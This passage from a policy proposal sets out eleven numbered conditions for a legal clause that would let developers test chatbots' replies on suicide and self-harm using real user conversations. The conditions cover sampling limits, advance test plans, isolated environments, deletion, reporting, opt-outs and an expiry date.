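2. **A closed list of harms.** The first entry could be replies that encourage or help with suicide or self-harm. "Safety" alone would cover almost any study of users. The list should stand in the clause itself, so that a later change to Article 55 does not silently widen or narrow the permission.
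3. **Other data first.** The tester must try invented and volunteered conversations and record what they could not show. They may be enough, as the longer invented conversations in Anthropic's tests show.
4. **A fixed sample from existing records.** The tester must justify the size with a calculation and may not keep conversations longer in case a future test needs them. The clause must cover the automated search as well as the sample, or nobody could lawfully find the relevant conversations.
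5. **A test plan that the authority receives in advance.** It could have, say, 15 working days to object, and one plan could cover several versions of a model. This creates a record against which an inspector can check the test, without making every developer wait months. In an emergency, the tester could start at once and file the plan within 24 hours.
6. **A separate environment with a reviewed exit.** Only totals and newly written examples may leave, and nobody may train a model on the sample. This makes reuse difficult even for a company that wants it. Outside clinicians may work inside, because the developer should not be the only judge of its chatbot's replies.
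7. **No decisions about the people in the sample.** The company may not suspend their accounts, advertise to them or report them to the police on the basis of the test. Otherwise people in crisis would have reason to hide their thoughts. Helping someone in immediate danger is a task for the live product. Anthropic, for example, uses software that detects signs of suicidal thoughts during a conversation and displays a link to a helpline.
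8. **Deletion by a fixed date, which an outsider verifies.** Ninety days might be enough to grade the replies and check the result. A court or a later government cannot seize conversations that no longer exist, although deleting the sample does not remove the originals from users' accounts.
9. **A duty to correct and report.** The tester must give the totals to the authority, and the provider must act on a dangerous failure, as a lender must under Regulation B. The totals should remain available as evidence, because a privilege would protect the company at the expense of people whom its chatbot had harmed.
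10. **Notice, an opt-out and compensation.** Users should learn that such tests take place and be able to exclude their conversations beforehand. The tester should report how many do so, since many refusals could distort the rate. The relatives and friends whom users mention cannot opt out of a test they know nothing about, so software must mask names and other identifying details before anyone reads the text. Anyone whom a breach harms should be able to claim damages, as under the GDPR.
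11. **An expiry date.** The clause could lapse after four years unless lawmakers renewed it. By then the authority's records would show how many tests took place, what failures they found and whether anyone misused the data. If invented conversations had become good enough to measure the rate of dangerous replies, the permission would no longer be strictly necessary.
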